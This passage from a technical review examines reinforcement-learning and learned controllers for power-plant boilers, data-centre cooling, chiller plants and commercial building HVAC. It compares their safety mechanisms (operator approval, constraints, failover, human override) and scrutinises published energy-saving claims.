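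JD's other figures are less consistent. Li (2020), in *JDD Leaders Series*, reported gains of 0.55% at Nanning and 0.5% to 0.6% at Langfang, close to those in the trials. Hu later repeated a company claim that boilers with the system reached 93.9% in a March test, compared with 92.75% for boilers without it. The 1.15-percentage-point difference is almost twice the largest gain in the table, and if the test compared different boilers, it may partly reflect differences between them. Li also wrote that a 600-megawatt unit would burn 3,600 tonnes less coal a year and emit almost 90,000 tonnes less carbon dioxide. The emissions figure cannot be right, because burning even 3,600 tonnes of pure carbon would produce only about 13,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

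### What kept the boilers within their limits

Zhan and colleagues say the system ensured safe operation at all four stations and passed acceptance checks by industry experts. They do not report how often a boiler exceeded a limit, triggered an alarm or tripped, with the system or before it.

They also do not compare boiler policies trained with and without the cost constraint. Their only published test of the constraint was on a simulated running robot, with cost defined as the torque the policy applied to the joints. The total cost stayed below each of the three limits they tried. But torque was the policy's output, so the program could calculate the cost directly from the action. Furnace pressure also depends on how the boiler responds, and Lawrence and colleagues identify limits on plant conditions as the harder case for RL.

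The operators' contribution is easier to identify, because every change went through them. They could refuse a recommendation, carry out part of it or wait to see what happened. If they rejected a dangerous one, the boiler would have run as safely as if the policy had never made it, so the trials tested the policy and the operators together.

Operator approval also changed the control task. The policy was trained in steps of 20 to 30 seconds, with each action taking effect immediately. An operator who has to consider 30 to 50 recommended values cannot work that fast, and may change some settings minutes later and leave others alone. The policy can update its recommendations from new readings, but it was not trained with an operator who followed only some of its advice. Delays probably do little harm at a steady load but could matter more when demand changes quickly. The six trials include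 no results for load changes.

Large boilers normally have trips that cut off the fuel if, for example, the flame goes out or the furnace pressure moves too far from normal. The stations presumably kept theirs in service, but Zhan and colleagues do not mention trips, interlocks or fixed bounds on the recommended values, so how much protection these provided is unknown. Japan's guideline has no force in China, but under it a company would need a full SIL assessment if a wrong recommendation could kill someone despite the trips, even though the policy only supplies information.

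The six trials lasted less than ten hours in total, compared with 840 hours for the first closed-loop run on the butadiene column. They showed that operators could use the recommendations without an obvious problem, but were too short to reveal rare failures. The stations may have gained much more experience in daily use, but the developers have not published it.

### Work since the trials

The developers planned to retrain the policy every few months as equipment aged. Retraining could also correct some of the policy's mistakes. Operators decide whether to try each unusual setting it recommends, which allows cautious experiments on the boiler. If they try one, the result enters the records, and the next version can learn from it. Zhan and colleagues do not explain how they would test a retrained version before operators saw its recommendations.

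It is unclear whether the four stations still use DeepThermal. Other Chinese groups have kept working on automatic combustion tuning, often with different methods. *Research and Application of Intelligent Combustion Optimization Control Technology* (Liu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) combines physical and statistical models of a boiler with a search for its best settings. *A synergetic control framework for pulverizing systems of coal-fired power plants* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs RL with dynamic matrix control, an established form of MPC, to help coal mills adjust to changes in load.

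A boiler efficiency gain of half a percentage point may not require RL. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *关于拟提名2025年度天津市科学技术奖项目的公示* (2025), a notice of nominations for a Tianjin science prize, claims an efficiency gain of at least 0.5% for a boiler control system that it does not describe as RL. The system uses rapid measurements of temperature throughout the furnace and has layered safety protection. The claimed gain is about as large as those in the DeepThermal trials, but it comes from a prize nomination and has no stated baseline, so it does not show which method is better.

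Zhan has also moved from advisory mode to closed-loop control, though on different equipment. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues let a policy trained on past records control cooling units in a working data centre.

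## Data-centre cooling, from recommendations to direct control

Data-centre servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the cooling system has to remove day and night. In one common layout, a water loop takes the heat from the air around the servers, and a second loop carries it to cooling towers outside. The pumps, fans, valves and local controllers that hold each setpoint resemble those in a process plant, but the hazards are milder. Overheating can damage servers and interrupt services, but it cannot release flammable liquid, so a good record in a data centre is only partial evidence about a chemical plant.

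Google and its AI company DeepMind had a learned system advising cooling operators by 2016. By 2018 the system was changing the settings itself.

### Recommendations that operators carried out

Kava (2014) recounts in *Better data centers through machine learning* that the work began as a side project of Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-centre team. Gao trained a neural network on operating records to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, electrical losses and everything else add 10% to the equipment's consumption. Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, reports an average error of 0.004, or 0.4% at that PUE. The error is about 4% of the 10% overhead, which is the part better cooling can reduce.

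DeepMind's researchers then helped turn the predictions into advice. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe a group of networks that predicted average future PUE from temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. Two more groups predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the program could avoid recommending settings that would break an operating limit. In this advisory mode, operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

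Evans and Gao tested the system at a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off, and published a graph of one typical day. PUE fell sharply when they turned the recommendations on and jumped back when they turned them off. This is better evidence than a comparison with the previous year, because weather and server load have less time to change. Evans and Gao report 40% less energy for cooling and a 15% smaller PUE overhead. At a PUE of 1.10, a 15% smaller overhead would lower PUE to 1.085 and save about 1.4% of the building's total energy.

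They do not say how many days the test lasted, and describe the saving as "up to" 40% in one place and a consistent 40% in another. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) mentions later criticism that the claim was neither peer-reviewed nor reproducible.

### One five-minute control cycle

The operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out and supervise. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual step, even though operator approval was a safeguard.

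The system that replaced their manual work repeats the following cycle every five minutes:

1. A program in Google's cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards combinations whose effects it cannot predict confidently, then looks for the lowest energy use that satisfies the safety constraints.
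4. It checks the chosen settings against a list of constraints that the operators have defined.
5. It sends the settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints.
6. The local system applies the settings that pass.

Gamble and Gao do not explain how the program calculates its confidence. A DeepMind patent filed in January 2017 describes a method it may have used. Evans, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks*, train several networks on different random samples of the same records. Where the records are plentiful, the networks tend to agree. Where they are sparse, the predictions spread out, and the program can count the spread against a setting. A simple version would rank each combination by

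score = average predicted PUE + α × spread

and choose the lowest score. Suppose one combination has a predicted PUE of 1.090 with a spread of 0.002, and another has 1.085 with a spread of 0.010. With α = 1, the scores are 1.092 and 1.095, so the program prefers the first combination even though its predicted PUE is higher.

The settings in the patent include cooling-tower setpoints, valve positions, pump speeds and the number of cooling units running. Evans and colleagues also describe the opposite ranking, which favours combinations with a wide spread in the networks' predictions so that the networks can learn from the result, though this would mean experimenting on a live building. Gamble and Gao say their system eliminates low-confidence actions, so it presumably did little such experimenting.

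### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, two of which screen commands before they reach the equipment. One of these, uncertainty estimation, removes settings whose effects the program cannot predict confidently, which helps where there are few records. It is less useful against an error present in all the records, such as a sensor that has always read low, because every network will learn the same error.

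The other screen is two-layer verification, the pair of checks in steps 4 and 5. If the cloud software makes a mistake or a fault corrupts the command in transit, the local check can still stop it. Operators set the constraints, but Gamble and Gao publish neither list, so it is unclear how many apply to the settings, which the local system can enforce, and how many apply to the resulting temperatures, which nobody can check in advance without a prediction.

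While the program is in control, continuous monitoring checks for violations of the safety constraints, so it can catch a permitted command that has an unexpected effect. The cloud program also stays in constant communication with the physical equipment, presumably so that each can detect when the other stops responding. Gamble and Gao do not say how long the local system would keep the last settings if the link failed.

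The remaining four mechanisms concern leaving AI control:

- Automatic failover moves the system to a "neutral state" if the program violates a safety constraint. Gamble and Gao do not define this state.
- Smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during a failover, since changing many setpoints at once could itself upset the cooling.
- The site's conventional rules and heuristics remain available as a backup.
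- Human override lets an operator end AI control at any time, and the operator's action takes precedence over the program's.

Gamble and Gao do not say how much time and cooling capacity the constraints leave for recovery under the conventional rules after a violation. They also report no counts of failovers, overrides or rejected commands, which would show how often the program needed correcting.

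The design combines output bounds with override and fallback. None of the eight mechanisms is an independent interlock. The local checks run in the system that handles ordinary control, as does the fallback in the Darmstadt heating network. Large chillers normally have their own protective cut-outs, which probably stayed in service, but Gamble and Gao do not discuss them.

### Savings within a narrower range

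Savings in electricity per unit of cooling, measured against performance before AI control, grew from 12% when direct control began to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples in September 2017 to more than 80 million in July 2018.

Gamble and Gao's graph does not rule out other causes. It uses a historical baseline instead of the on/off test of 2016, and it covers less than a year. One operator praised the program for using winter weather to produce colder water, so the season affected how much it could save. The performance line shows a trailing twelve-month figure, which would normally even out the seasons, but direct control had been running for only nine months. Gamble and Gao do not explain how they calculated the earlier points.

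Google deliberately kept the program within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Gamble and Gao do not estimate how much more the program could have saved. The difference between the savings reported in 2016 (40%) and 2018 (30%) is not a reliable estimate either, because the two figures use different measures and baselines.

They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each extension would allow settings that the program had not used under direct control, so a good record inside the old range would be little evidence of how they would perform. Google could have had operators approve the new settings again for a while, but Gamble and Gao do not describe how it would approve an extension.

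### Whether this was reinforcement learning

The 2016 system used networks trained by supervised learning on past records to predict PUE, then searched for settings with a low predicted PUE. It was not RL in the strict sense, because it did not need to learn from the rewards of its own actions.

The 2018 system is harder to classify. Gamble and Gao do not call it RL, but it applied its own choices to the equipment and improved as data accumulated. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, later adapted a similar core algorithm for chiller plants in other buildings. In their version, networks value each possible action by estimating energy use over a fixed period after it. The program usually picks the action with the best estimated value, and engineers retrain the networks daily on the latest results. Luo and colleagues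 call this "a form of policy iteration", a standard RL method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. If Google retrained its data-centre controller on its own results in the same way, RL is a fair description.

Google used the label "RL" loosely. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of a separate controller for the air on a server floor, calling it an RL agent in the abstract and MPC in the title. Both names have some justification, because the controller learned a model of the floor from data and used that model to plan its moves.

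The choice of method also affects safety. A program that compares many candidate settings at each step can rule out the unacceptable ones before it chooses. A policy network normally produces one output, which engineers can only limit or reject afterwards.

### Meta's airflow controller

Meta, the owner of Facebook, trained its controller on a simulator. Meta (2022) said that experimenting on a live data centre was risky because one miscalculation could cause problems such as a loss of power. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the resulting policy, which had been setting the airflow in one data-centre region since a pilot began in 2021.

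Most of the company's data centres at the time were cooled with outside air. Equipment on the upper floor filters the air, mixes it with warm exhaust if it is too cold, and sprays it with water if it is too hot or dry. Fans then push it down to the servers. The air has to stay between 18 °C and 30 °C, with a relative humidity of 13% to 80%. Separate control loops handle temperature, humidity and airflow. The policy replaced only the calculation of the airflow setpoint, which the building management system had based on a few inputs such as server load and the pressure difference across the racks.

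The simulator calculates heat flow and energy use from the building's geometry, materials and equipment. During training, the program starts from a recorded situation, tries different airflows in the simulator and updates the policy using the choices with the best reward. The simulator also lets Meta train a policy for a new building before the building has any records.

With too little airflow, hot exhaust can flow back to the front of the servers. Meta therefore trained the policy to keep the temperature rise below a threshold in the cold aisle, where servers draw in air, or to keep the pressure there higher than in the hot aisle behind them. Meta does not say whether a separate program also enforced a minimum airflow on the live system.

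Over a pilot of a couple of years, the policy cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. The change in airflow may have been small, because a fan's power use is roughly proportional to the cube of its speed, so slowing every fan by 7% would save about 20% of the energy. Meta reports that the temperature stayed within specification. It does not report the number of hours under the policy's control, how often staff intervened or what replaced the policy if it failed.

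Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the RL approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. "Closed-loop" in the title refers to a sealed coolant circuit and has nothing to do with operator approval. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use such circuits instead of air cooling. The expansion shows Meta's confidence in the controller, but the report provides no new measurements. It repeats the pilot's savings without giving fleet-wide results, the number of sites or the safeguards in use.

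### Offline RL in two server rooms

Zhan and colleagues took a different approach from Meta's because they considered an accurate simulator of a server room too hard to build. In their 2025 paper, they trained policies entirely on past records and tested them in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The servers there were in live use by a large video-sharing website.

One room had 11 air-cooling units and the other had 10. The units blow air over coils of cold water, and the policy set each unit's fan speed and water-valve opening every five minutes. This was direct control, because a server in the data centre sent these values to the units in place of the usual PID controllers' output. The software averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes, but this also means that an urgent correction takes about 20 minutes to reach full strength.

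The records covered 20 months for Room A and 15 months for Room B. They were narrow, because PID control had run the units throughout and staff had seldom changed its temperature setpoints. To learn from such data, the group built a model that predicts how the room will change after an action, and a companion model that predicts the same change in reverse. The two predictions should cancel out. The policy was then chosen to maximise the average of

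λQ(s, a) − (a − a_rec)² − ℓ

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, a_rec is the recorded action, and ℓ measures how far the two predictions are from cancelling. The second term keeps the policy close to past practice, and the third discourages actions for which the model contradicts itself. A larger λ gives more weight to the estimated value. As with the boiler policy, these terms shape training and do not restrict the finished policy's commands.

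The temperature limit was part of the reward:

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σln(1 + exp(T − 25)) − β₃Σv − β₄Σln(1 + exp(T_out − T_max))

Here f is each unit's fan speed and v its valve opening. T is the temperature at each cold-aisle sensor, with a limit of 25 °C, and T_out is the temperature of the air leaving each unit, with limit T_max. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the β values set the weights. With T in °C, the logarithm for one sensor is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. The penalty therefore starts before the limit and grows steadily beyond it, but it does not rule out an action at any temperature. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

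The data centre's operator imposed a firmer restriction by limiting how many air units the policy could control. It allowed four per room at first, then six, then all. While some units stayed under PID control, they could partly compensate for the others' mistakes. The savings below are reductions in the ratio of the air units' energy use to the servers' energy use, compared with PID control on two days in May 2024.

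| Units under the policy | Saving in Room A | Saving in Room B | Length of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% | Three daytime runs of 6.5 to 7.5 hours |
| 6 | 16% | 16% | About six days |
| All | 21% | 20% | 24 hours in Room A, about 55 hours in Room B |

Zhan and colleagues report no violation of the temperature or operating limits in more than 2,000 hours of tests in 2024. Most of this testing provides little evidence about full control. The longest run they describe lasted 14 days with four units in Room B, and the full-control runs in the table total only about 80 hours. PID control also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C during a matching 14-day run, so staying below the limit did not distinguish the two methods.

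The full-control runs took place in October and November, about six months after the PID days in the table. The group also compared the hours just before and after the policy took over, when server loads were similar, and again found a clear drop in energy use, so seasonal differences alone are unlikely to explain the result.

The savings apply only to the air units. In Room A, those units used about 25 kW, so a 21% saving was roughly 5 kW in a room whose servers used about 550 kW. The policy generally slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further, which could have shifted some energy use to the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. Zhan and colleagues found no significant change in the water's temperature or the pump frequency, but they did not publish the chillers' energy use.

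They checked the policies against past records and inspected their output before letting them control the units. Unlike Gamble and Gao, they do not describe an automatic fallback, an operator override or limits on commands narrower than the full range of the fans and valves. The data centre may well have had all three. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, and gives far more detail than the posts by Google and Meta. Global Data Solutions, which employs four of the co-authors, provided part of the funding and supported the experiments.

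The group also built a small test room with 22 servers and one air unit, where a mistake would matter less. Several control methods each ran the unit for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter cold-aisle limit of 22 °C. The group's own policy stayed within the limit. Policies from two other RL algorithms, also trained on past records, saved energy but controlled temperature poorly. These failures on real equipment show that a policy can learn to save energy from ordinary operating data without learning to keep within the temperature limit. Zhan and colleagues did not try the rival methods in the production rooms because they could not be confident that those methods were safe enough.

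## Chiller plants and commercial building products

Many large buildings cool their rooms with water from a central chiller plant. Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane Technologies adapted a learned controller from Google's data-centre system and let it run two of these plants on alternate days for about three months each. Their 2022 paper describes the controller's constraints, its settings and many of the faults they met, far more than the sellers of similar products have published.

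A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that moves heat from the water circulating through the building to a second loop, which feeds the cooling towers. The equipment can share this work in different ways. If the tower fans run harder, for example, the second loop gets colder and the chillers need less power. In most chiller plants, a fixed set of rules called the sequence of operations determines how the work is divided. It runs in the building management system (BMS), the building's counterpart to a process plant's DCS.

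The learned controller, BCOOLER, replaced those rules while it was active. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 values. At one site these included a water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow in the second loop, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. Luo and colleagues call the values "recommendations", but once an operator had switched on AI control, the BMS accepted them without further approval. In this closed-loop mode, the existing control loops still ran the equipment.

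### Turning managers' requirements into constraints

A facility manager can usually tell whether a particular situation is acceptable, but it is much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance as inequalities a program can use. The managers at these sites had never had to do this. The group arrived at 83 constraints after many discussions with them and with Trane.

Of these constraints, 59 applied to the program's actions. A simple one might keep a chiller's temperature setpoint at or below 42 °F (about 6 °C). The program could check such a limit exactly before sending a command. The other 24 applied to the resulting sensor readings. One might require that the chilled water not rise above 45 °F (about 7 °C). The program had to predict these readings because they also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. Luo and colleagues concede that it may be impossible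 to guarantee this kind of constraint.

Some of the limits varied; for example, the upper limit on one temperature was calculated from six measurements and manager-chosen values using nested minimum and maximum functions. The group gives this complexity as one reason it did not train a policy network, which would have required designers to balance all the constraints against one another in the reward.

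The constraints also conflicted, sometimes leaving no permitted action, and the group had to work out with Trane which ones were necessary. At other times, BCOOLER would have chosen an action that the constraints forbade but the old rule-based controller was taking. In those cases, Trane and the group relaxed the constraints. Relaxing a limit is reasonable if the building has used the setting safely for years, but someone has to know why the limit was there, and the list of constraints was drawn up only "to the best of everyone's knowledge".

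### Removing unsafe actions before choosing

At each step the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the effects of each combination over the next 15 minutes. They estimated the plant's average power use and the highest or lowest reading of each constrained sensor. The program kept a combination only if, for every upper limit u,

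μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much the networks disagree. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the predicted peak is 44.6 °F. With a spread of 0.3 °F, the total is 44.9 °F and the combination stays. With a spread of 0.6 °F, the total is 45.2 °F and the program discards it.

The margin is fairly small. Even if the spread described the prediction error perfectly and the errors were normally distributed, a combination that only just passed the filter would break the limit about one time in six. Luo and colleagues accepted this because the managers could tolerate small violations of these constraints.

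From the remaining combinations, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted power use plus spread, much as in DeepMind's data-centre patent. In 5% of steps it experimented by using the opposite ranking and choosing at random, with better-scoring combinations more likely to be picked. At 288 steps a day, that would be about 14 experiments on each full day of control, all limited to combinations that had passed the same filter.

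To protect the chillers, the managers did not want them to switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before stopping one, the controller would need to know that the others could handle the load for that long, but its forecast covered only 15 minutes. The group therefore used ordinary rules, instead of the learned part, to decide how many chillers to run. It left out decisions about the order in which the chillers take turns, because the effects of those decisions last for weeks.

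### Returning control to the building

The sequence of operations controlled each plant by default. An operator had to flip a switch in the BMS before BCOOLER's settings could reach the equipment. The BMS still ran its own safety checks and could modify a setting.

AI control ended automatically if a constraint was violated by more than a tolerable amount, or if BCOOLER produced no action because of a software bug or conflicting constraints. The research group or Trane could also disconnect BCOOLER if its settings made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

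This combines output bounds with override and fallback. The fallback was good because the old rules had been running the same plant for months and kept running it every other day throughout the trial. Luo and colleagues do not report how often it was needed outside the planned changeovers, but it was needed at least sometimes, since they mention discovering some faulty data only after the building had "kicked out" the controller.

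### Savings at the two sites

The first site was a university campus, where one chiller plant served several buildings. The second was a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Compared with the sequence of operations, BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the campus and about 13% less at the commercial building.

The two controllers ran on alternate days, so each operated in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each change, when the plant might still have been responding to the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each. Trane had also tuned the old rules while preparing the buildings, so BCOOLER was measured against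 a stronger baseline than it would be in an average plant.

The percentages cover the chiller plant but not the fans that blow air through the building. If BCOOLER saved energy by supplying warmer water, those fans may have used more energy, which would reduce the saving for the building as a whole.

The trials also took place between seasons. In the weather breakdown for July to November 2021, BCOOLER did best on cool days with a light load, and gained less when the plant was close to full capacity and there were fewer ways to divide the load. A trial confined to the hottest months would probably have found a smaller saving. The saving grew over the months, but the weather was cooling and the group was still fixing software, so the growth does not show how much BCOOLER learned.

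BCOOLER kept within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old rule-based controller. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the BCOOLER trials as a real case of RL in commercial cooling, but describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### Records, sensors and a shortage of data

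The group had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER had to learn from records. These covered less than a year of operation under the old rules, which had kept many settings constant. Networks trained on this data predicted energy use well without using the settings, because weather and load explained nearly everything. A controller built on such a network has no basis for choosing one setting over another.

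An ordinary accuracy score did not reveal this. Luo and colleagues wrote a few dozen checks based on engineering knowledge, such as lowering a chiller's setpoint by half a degree and seeing whether the predicted energy use changed by the right amount. They used the combined result to decide whether to deploy a new model. In the end they trained only on data produced by BCOOLER, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much. The controller generated about 300 examples a day while running, and the managers expected it to match the old rules within a few weeks.

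Sensors also caused trouble, with some sticking at one value, some jumping, and others drifting out of calibration. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main thermometer would read 45 °F, its limit. The group presents this as an improvement, which it is if the main thermometer is right. If the main thermometer instead reads 2 °F low, the water is actually at 47 °F and violates the limit, even though the reading meets it.

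Equipment changed as well. Cleaning a fouled heat exchanger, for example, immediately improves a chiller's efficiency, which makes older data misleading. Because so much was changing, the group could not test which of its fixes had helped. It concluded that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm would have worked without modification.

### BrainBox AI

Trane Technologies (2025) announced in January that it had bought BrainBox AI, a Montreal company whose software controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). More than 14,000 buildings used the software, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2024). Trane had also worked on BCOOLER, but its descriptions of the BrainBox AI product do not link the two.

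Public evidence suggests that BrainBox AI relies on predictive models. Its *Advancing AI for reduced building energy consumption* describes neural networks that forecast room temperatures up to six hours ahead, some using physical equations, and does not mention RL. The company claims 96% accuracy without defining it. Among the research papers that Trane Technologies lists for its BrainBox AI laboratory, the only one with RL in its title is about predicting which thermostat settings occupants prefer. Another proposes several cooperating controllers for one building, which could work with or without RL. Mtibaa, whose thesis includes a temperature-prediction paper written with BrainBox AI's technology chief, also worked on MPC for buildings with many zones. The product may use something similar, or it may combine forecasts with rules. Trane advertises it as "generative AI", but this does not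 identify the control method, because the language model in BrainBox AI's range belongs to a separate assistant for building staff.

The safeguards are easier to establish. In *Lifting the veil on BrainBox AI's data architecture*, Calado Varela, the company's control and safety manager, describes three lines of defence. The algorithms check themselves for anomalies. An automated "Guardian" and a set of rules based on standards from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, then check every command against conditions in the building. If both fail, a round-the-clock monitoring team steps in, which he says is extremely rare.

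When the software cannot resolve a problem, it releases the equipment to the building's own controls. Calado Varela gives the example of a building that has cooled to 10 °C at night because everything is off. The software raises an alert and releases the relevant equipment, and the building starts heating. Once the temperature is stable, the software takes over again. BCOOLER could not resume control by itself after Trane or the research group had disconnected it. Resuming automatically is convenient across thousands of buildings, but if a bad forecast caused the problem, the same forecast may cause it again the next night.

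An operator can overrule the software through BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment. BACnet gives each command a priority from 1 to 16, and the equipment follows the command with the lowest number. Priorities 1 and 2 are for life safety. BrainBox AI normally writes at 9 and a manual override uses 8, so if a technician stops a fan, it stays stopped until the technician clears the command. Anyone working inside the fan would still need to isolate its power supply.

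BACnet commands usually stay in force until something clears them. Calado Varela does not explain what clears BrainBox AI's last commands if a building loses its internet connection. The Guardian probably runs in the cloud, in which case the lost connection would cut it off from the building too.

According to BrainBox AI's *AI Control*, the company adapts its algorithms to each customer's equipment, preferences and comfort standards. *AI Control* does not specify who can change the comfort limits afterwards or how wide they normally are.

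### Comparable products

Siemens' *Comfort AI* (2026) uses a predictive thermal model of each zone in a building to calculate temperature setpoints every 15 minutes, and it sends them without human approval. Siemens does not mention RL. The customer sees how often each room has stayed within its comfort bounds and can switch the service off for a room, a floor or the whole building, with immediate effect. The data sheet does not describe what the room controls do after the service is switched off, which matters because Siemens also sells the service for buildings without a BMS.

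Siemens states in its terms of sale that the product is not designed for any high-risk system that depends on it to work properly. It aims for 98% availability, which allows about 175 hours of unplanned downtime a year in addition to planned maintenance. An office can tolerate these outages if its thermostats keep working without the service.

Nantum AI sells software that predicts a building's peak electricity demand with machine learning and responds with fixed rules. In a test described below, the rules cooled the building before the peak, then raised the supply air temperature in stages and slowed the fans. Engineers adjusted the setpoints, but the order of the stages did not change. Operators could turn the software off and set the minimum and maximum air pressure in the ducts.

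*BMS Supervisory AI*, from the smaller vendor ClimaMind, gives the clearest description of how such products divide control with the BMS. The software recommends or writes approved setpoint changes within bounds. The BMS keeps the local loops, alarms, manual override and fallback, along with the equipment's own safety devices. This is sales material, so it shows what the company intends rather than how well the product works.

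The equipment's built-in safety devices are the closest thing in these buildings to independent interlocks. A chiller normally shuts itself down if the water flow fails, the water nears freezing or the refrigerant pressure goes out of range, and a boiler has a high-temperature cut-out. These devices work regardless of the setpoint the software sends, but they protect only the equipment and don't prevent rooms from overheating.

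### Savings claims and independent tests

BrainBox AI claims energy savings of "up to 25%" and emission cuts of up to 40%. A building that performed at the top of the range would satisfy "up to" even if most of the others saved very little. The results for named sites are lower:

| System and site | Reported saving | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| BrainBox AI, three Amazon Grocery warehouses | Nearly 15% of energy use | Trane and its partners |
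| BrainBox AI, Loyola University, Chicago | 10% of HVAC energy costs | BrainBox AI |
| Nantum AI, Las Vegas courthouse | 4.3% of whole-building energy | US government |
| Nantum AI's software, Austin courthouse | 11% of whole-building energy, modelled | US government |
| Nantum AI's software, Dallas office building | 5% of whole-building energy, modelled | US government |

ACHR News reports that the Amazon result was more than double the original target and that deployment is planned at more than 30 sites, but it does not give the period or the baseline. The Loyola figure comes from a company case study summarised by Construction Dive. That project had outside partners, including the Center for the Built Environment at UC Berkeley, and PHCPPros names the Great Lakes Protection Fund as the funder. BrainBox AI says it tests new strategies by switching between them in random order, a sound method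 similar to the one used for BCOOLER, but it has not published results from such tests for the 25% claim.

The government figures come from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and tests new equipment in them with a national laboratory. Its first study, *EMIS with Automated System Optimization* (2022), took place during the pandemic, when many of the buildings were half empty and GSA required longer ventilation hours, so the researchers calculated the savings with models. The software ran the air handlers consistently at three of the four sites, and staff liked it, but it did not pay for itself. In Dallas, the annual subscription cost about $25,000 and the estimated saving was about $7,000. In Austin, the two were nearly equal.

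The later study, GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026), went less smoothly. It tested the software at a Las Vegas courthouse that was already efficient. Early on, the software let the air pressure in the ducts fall too low. Less air reached the rooms, people complained that the rooms felt muggy, and staff had to override the software. Engineers fixed that fault before the study ended, but temperatures also drifted too far from comfortable levels, and complaints about heat and cold increased. The building's operators eventually asked GSA to disable the software. GSA concluded that first-generation systems of this type probably need a person in the loop and that they are poorly suited to courtrooms.

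The 4.3% saving is a share of the whole building's energy, while BrainBox AI's 25% is a share of HVAC energy, so the two are not directly comparable. Building Design+Construction cites a government estimate that HVAC uses up to 44% of the energy in commercial buildings. If that was its share in Las Vegas, the software saved about 10% of HVAC energy, the same as at Loyola. But if the courthouse was running the longer pandemic hours in 2021, the baseline year, part of the saving would have come from ending them, unless the researchers corrected for the change in hours.

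Tests that cover only part of a building can also overestimate savings because heat moves between zones. Suppose a controller keeps one office at 18 °C in winter while the neighbouring offices stay at 21 °C. Heat passes through the walls into the cooler office, so its heater uses less energy and the neighbours' heaters use more. A meter on the test office records the whole reduction as a saving, while a whole-building meter avoids this error by including the neighbours' extra use. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) argues that this kind of error is common, and *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates When Controlling Only Part* (2026) examines heat from adjacent zones as a cause.

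Focus on Energy, a programme of Wisconsin's utilities, plans to test BrainBox AI's software in seven buildings between June and December 2026 as part of its *AI-Enabled HVAC Controls Field Study*. It will also test a rival product from Monaire, which claims savings of 18% to 25%, in thirteen smaller buildings. Owners had until mid-August to join, so many of the buildings will provide little or no summer data. Focus on Energy is also promising participants savings of 10% to 25%, although it has not yet measured any.

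### Why buildings are easier than chemical plants

The software's worst effect in Las Vegas was making people uncomfortable. Japan's guideline covers industrial plants, but its table would assign AISL 0 to a mistake that caused nothing worse than discomfort. The butadiene column could reach that level only with verified independent protection.

Buildings also change temperature slowly. If the heating stops, and ignoring heat from people and sunshine, the indoor temperature T follows

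T = T_out + (T₀ − T_out)·exp(−t/τ)

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, T₀ is the starting temperature, t is the time and τ is a constant that is larger for heavy, well-insulated buildings. Take a building at 20 °C on a freezing night, with τ at 40 hours. After four hours it is still at 18 °C, and it needs about 28 hours to reach 10 °C. A light building with τ at 10 hours gets there in about seven hours, which is within one night, as in Calado Varela's example. Either way, software or a person has hours to notice. When a distillation column loses its condenser, the pressure can become dangerous within minutes.

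This affects the fallback too. The old rules can take over a warm building at almost any point and cool it down, with some discomfort and extra electricity use. On a column, the conventional controller may have to take over when a level or pressure is already close to a trip. Because a building can recover more easily, Luo and colleagues could change controllers every day and let BCOOLER experiment, and they obtained a better comparison than any from the butadiene column.

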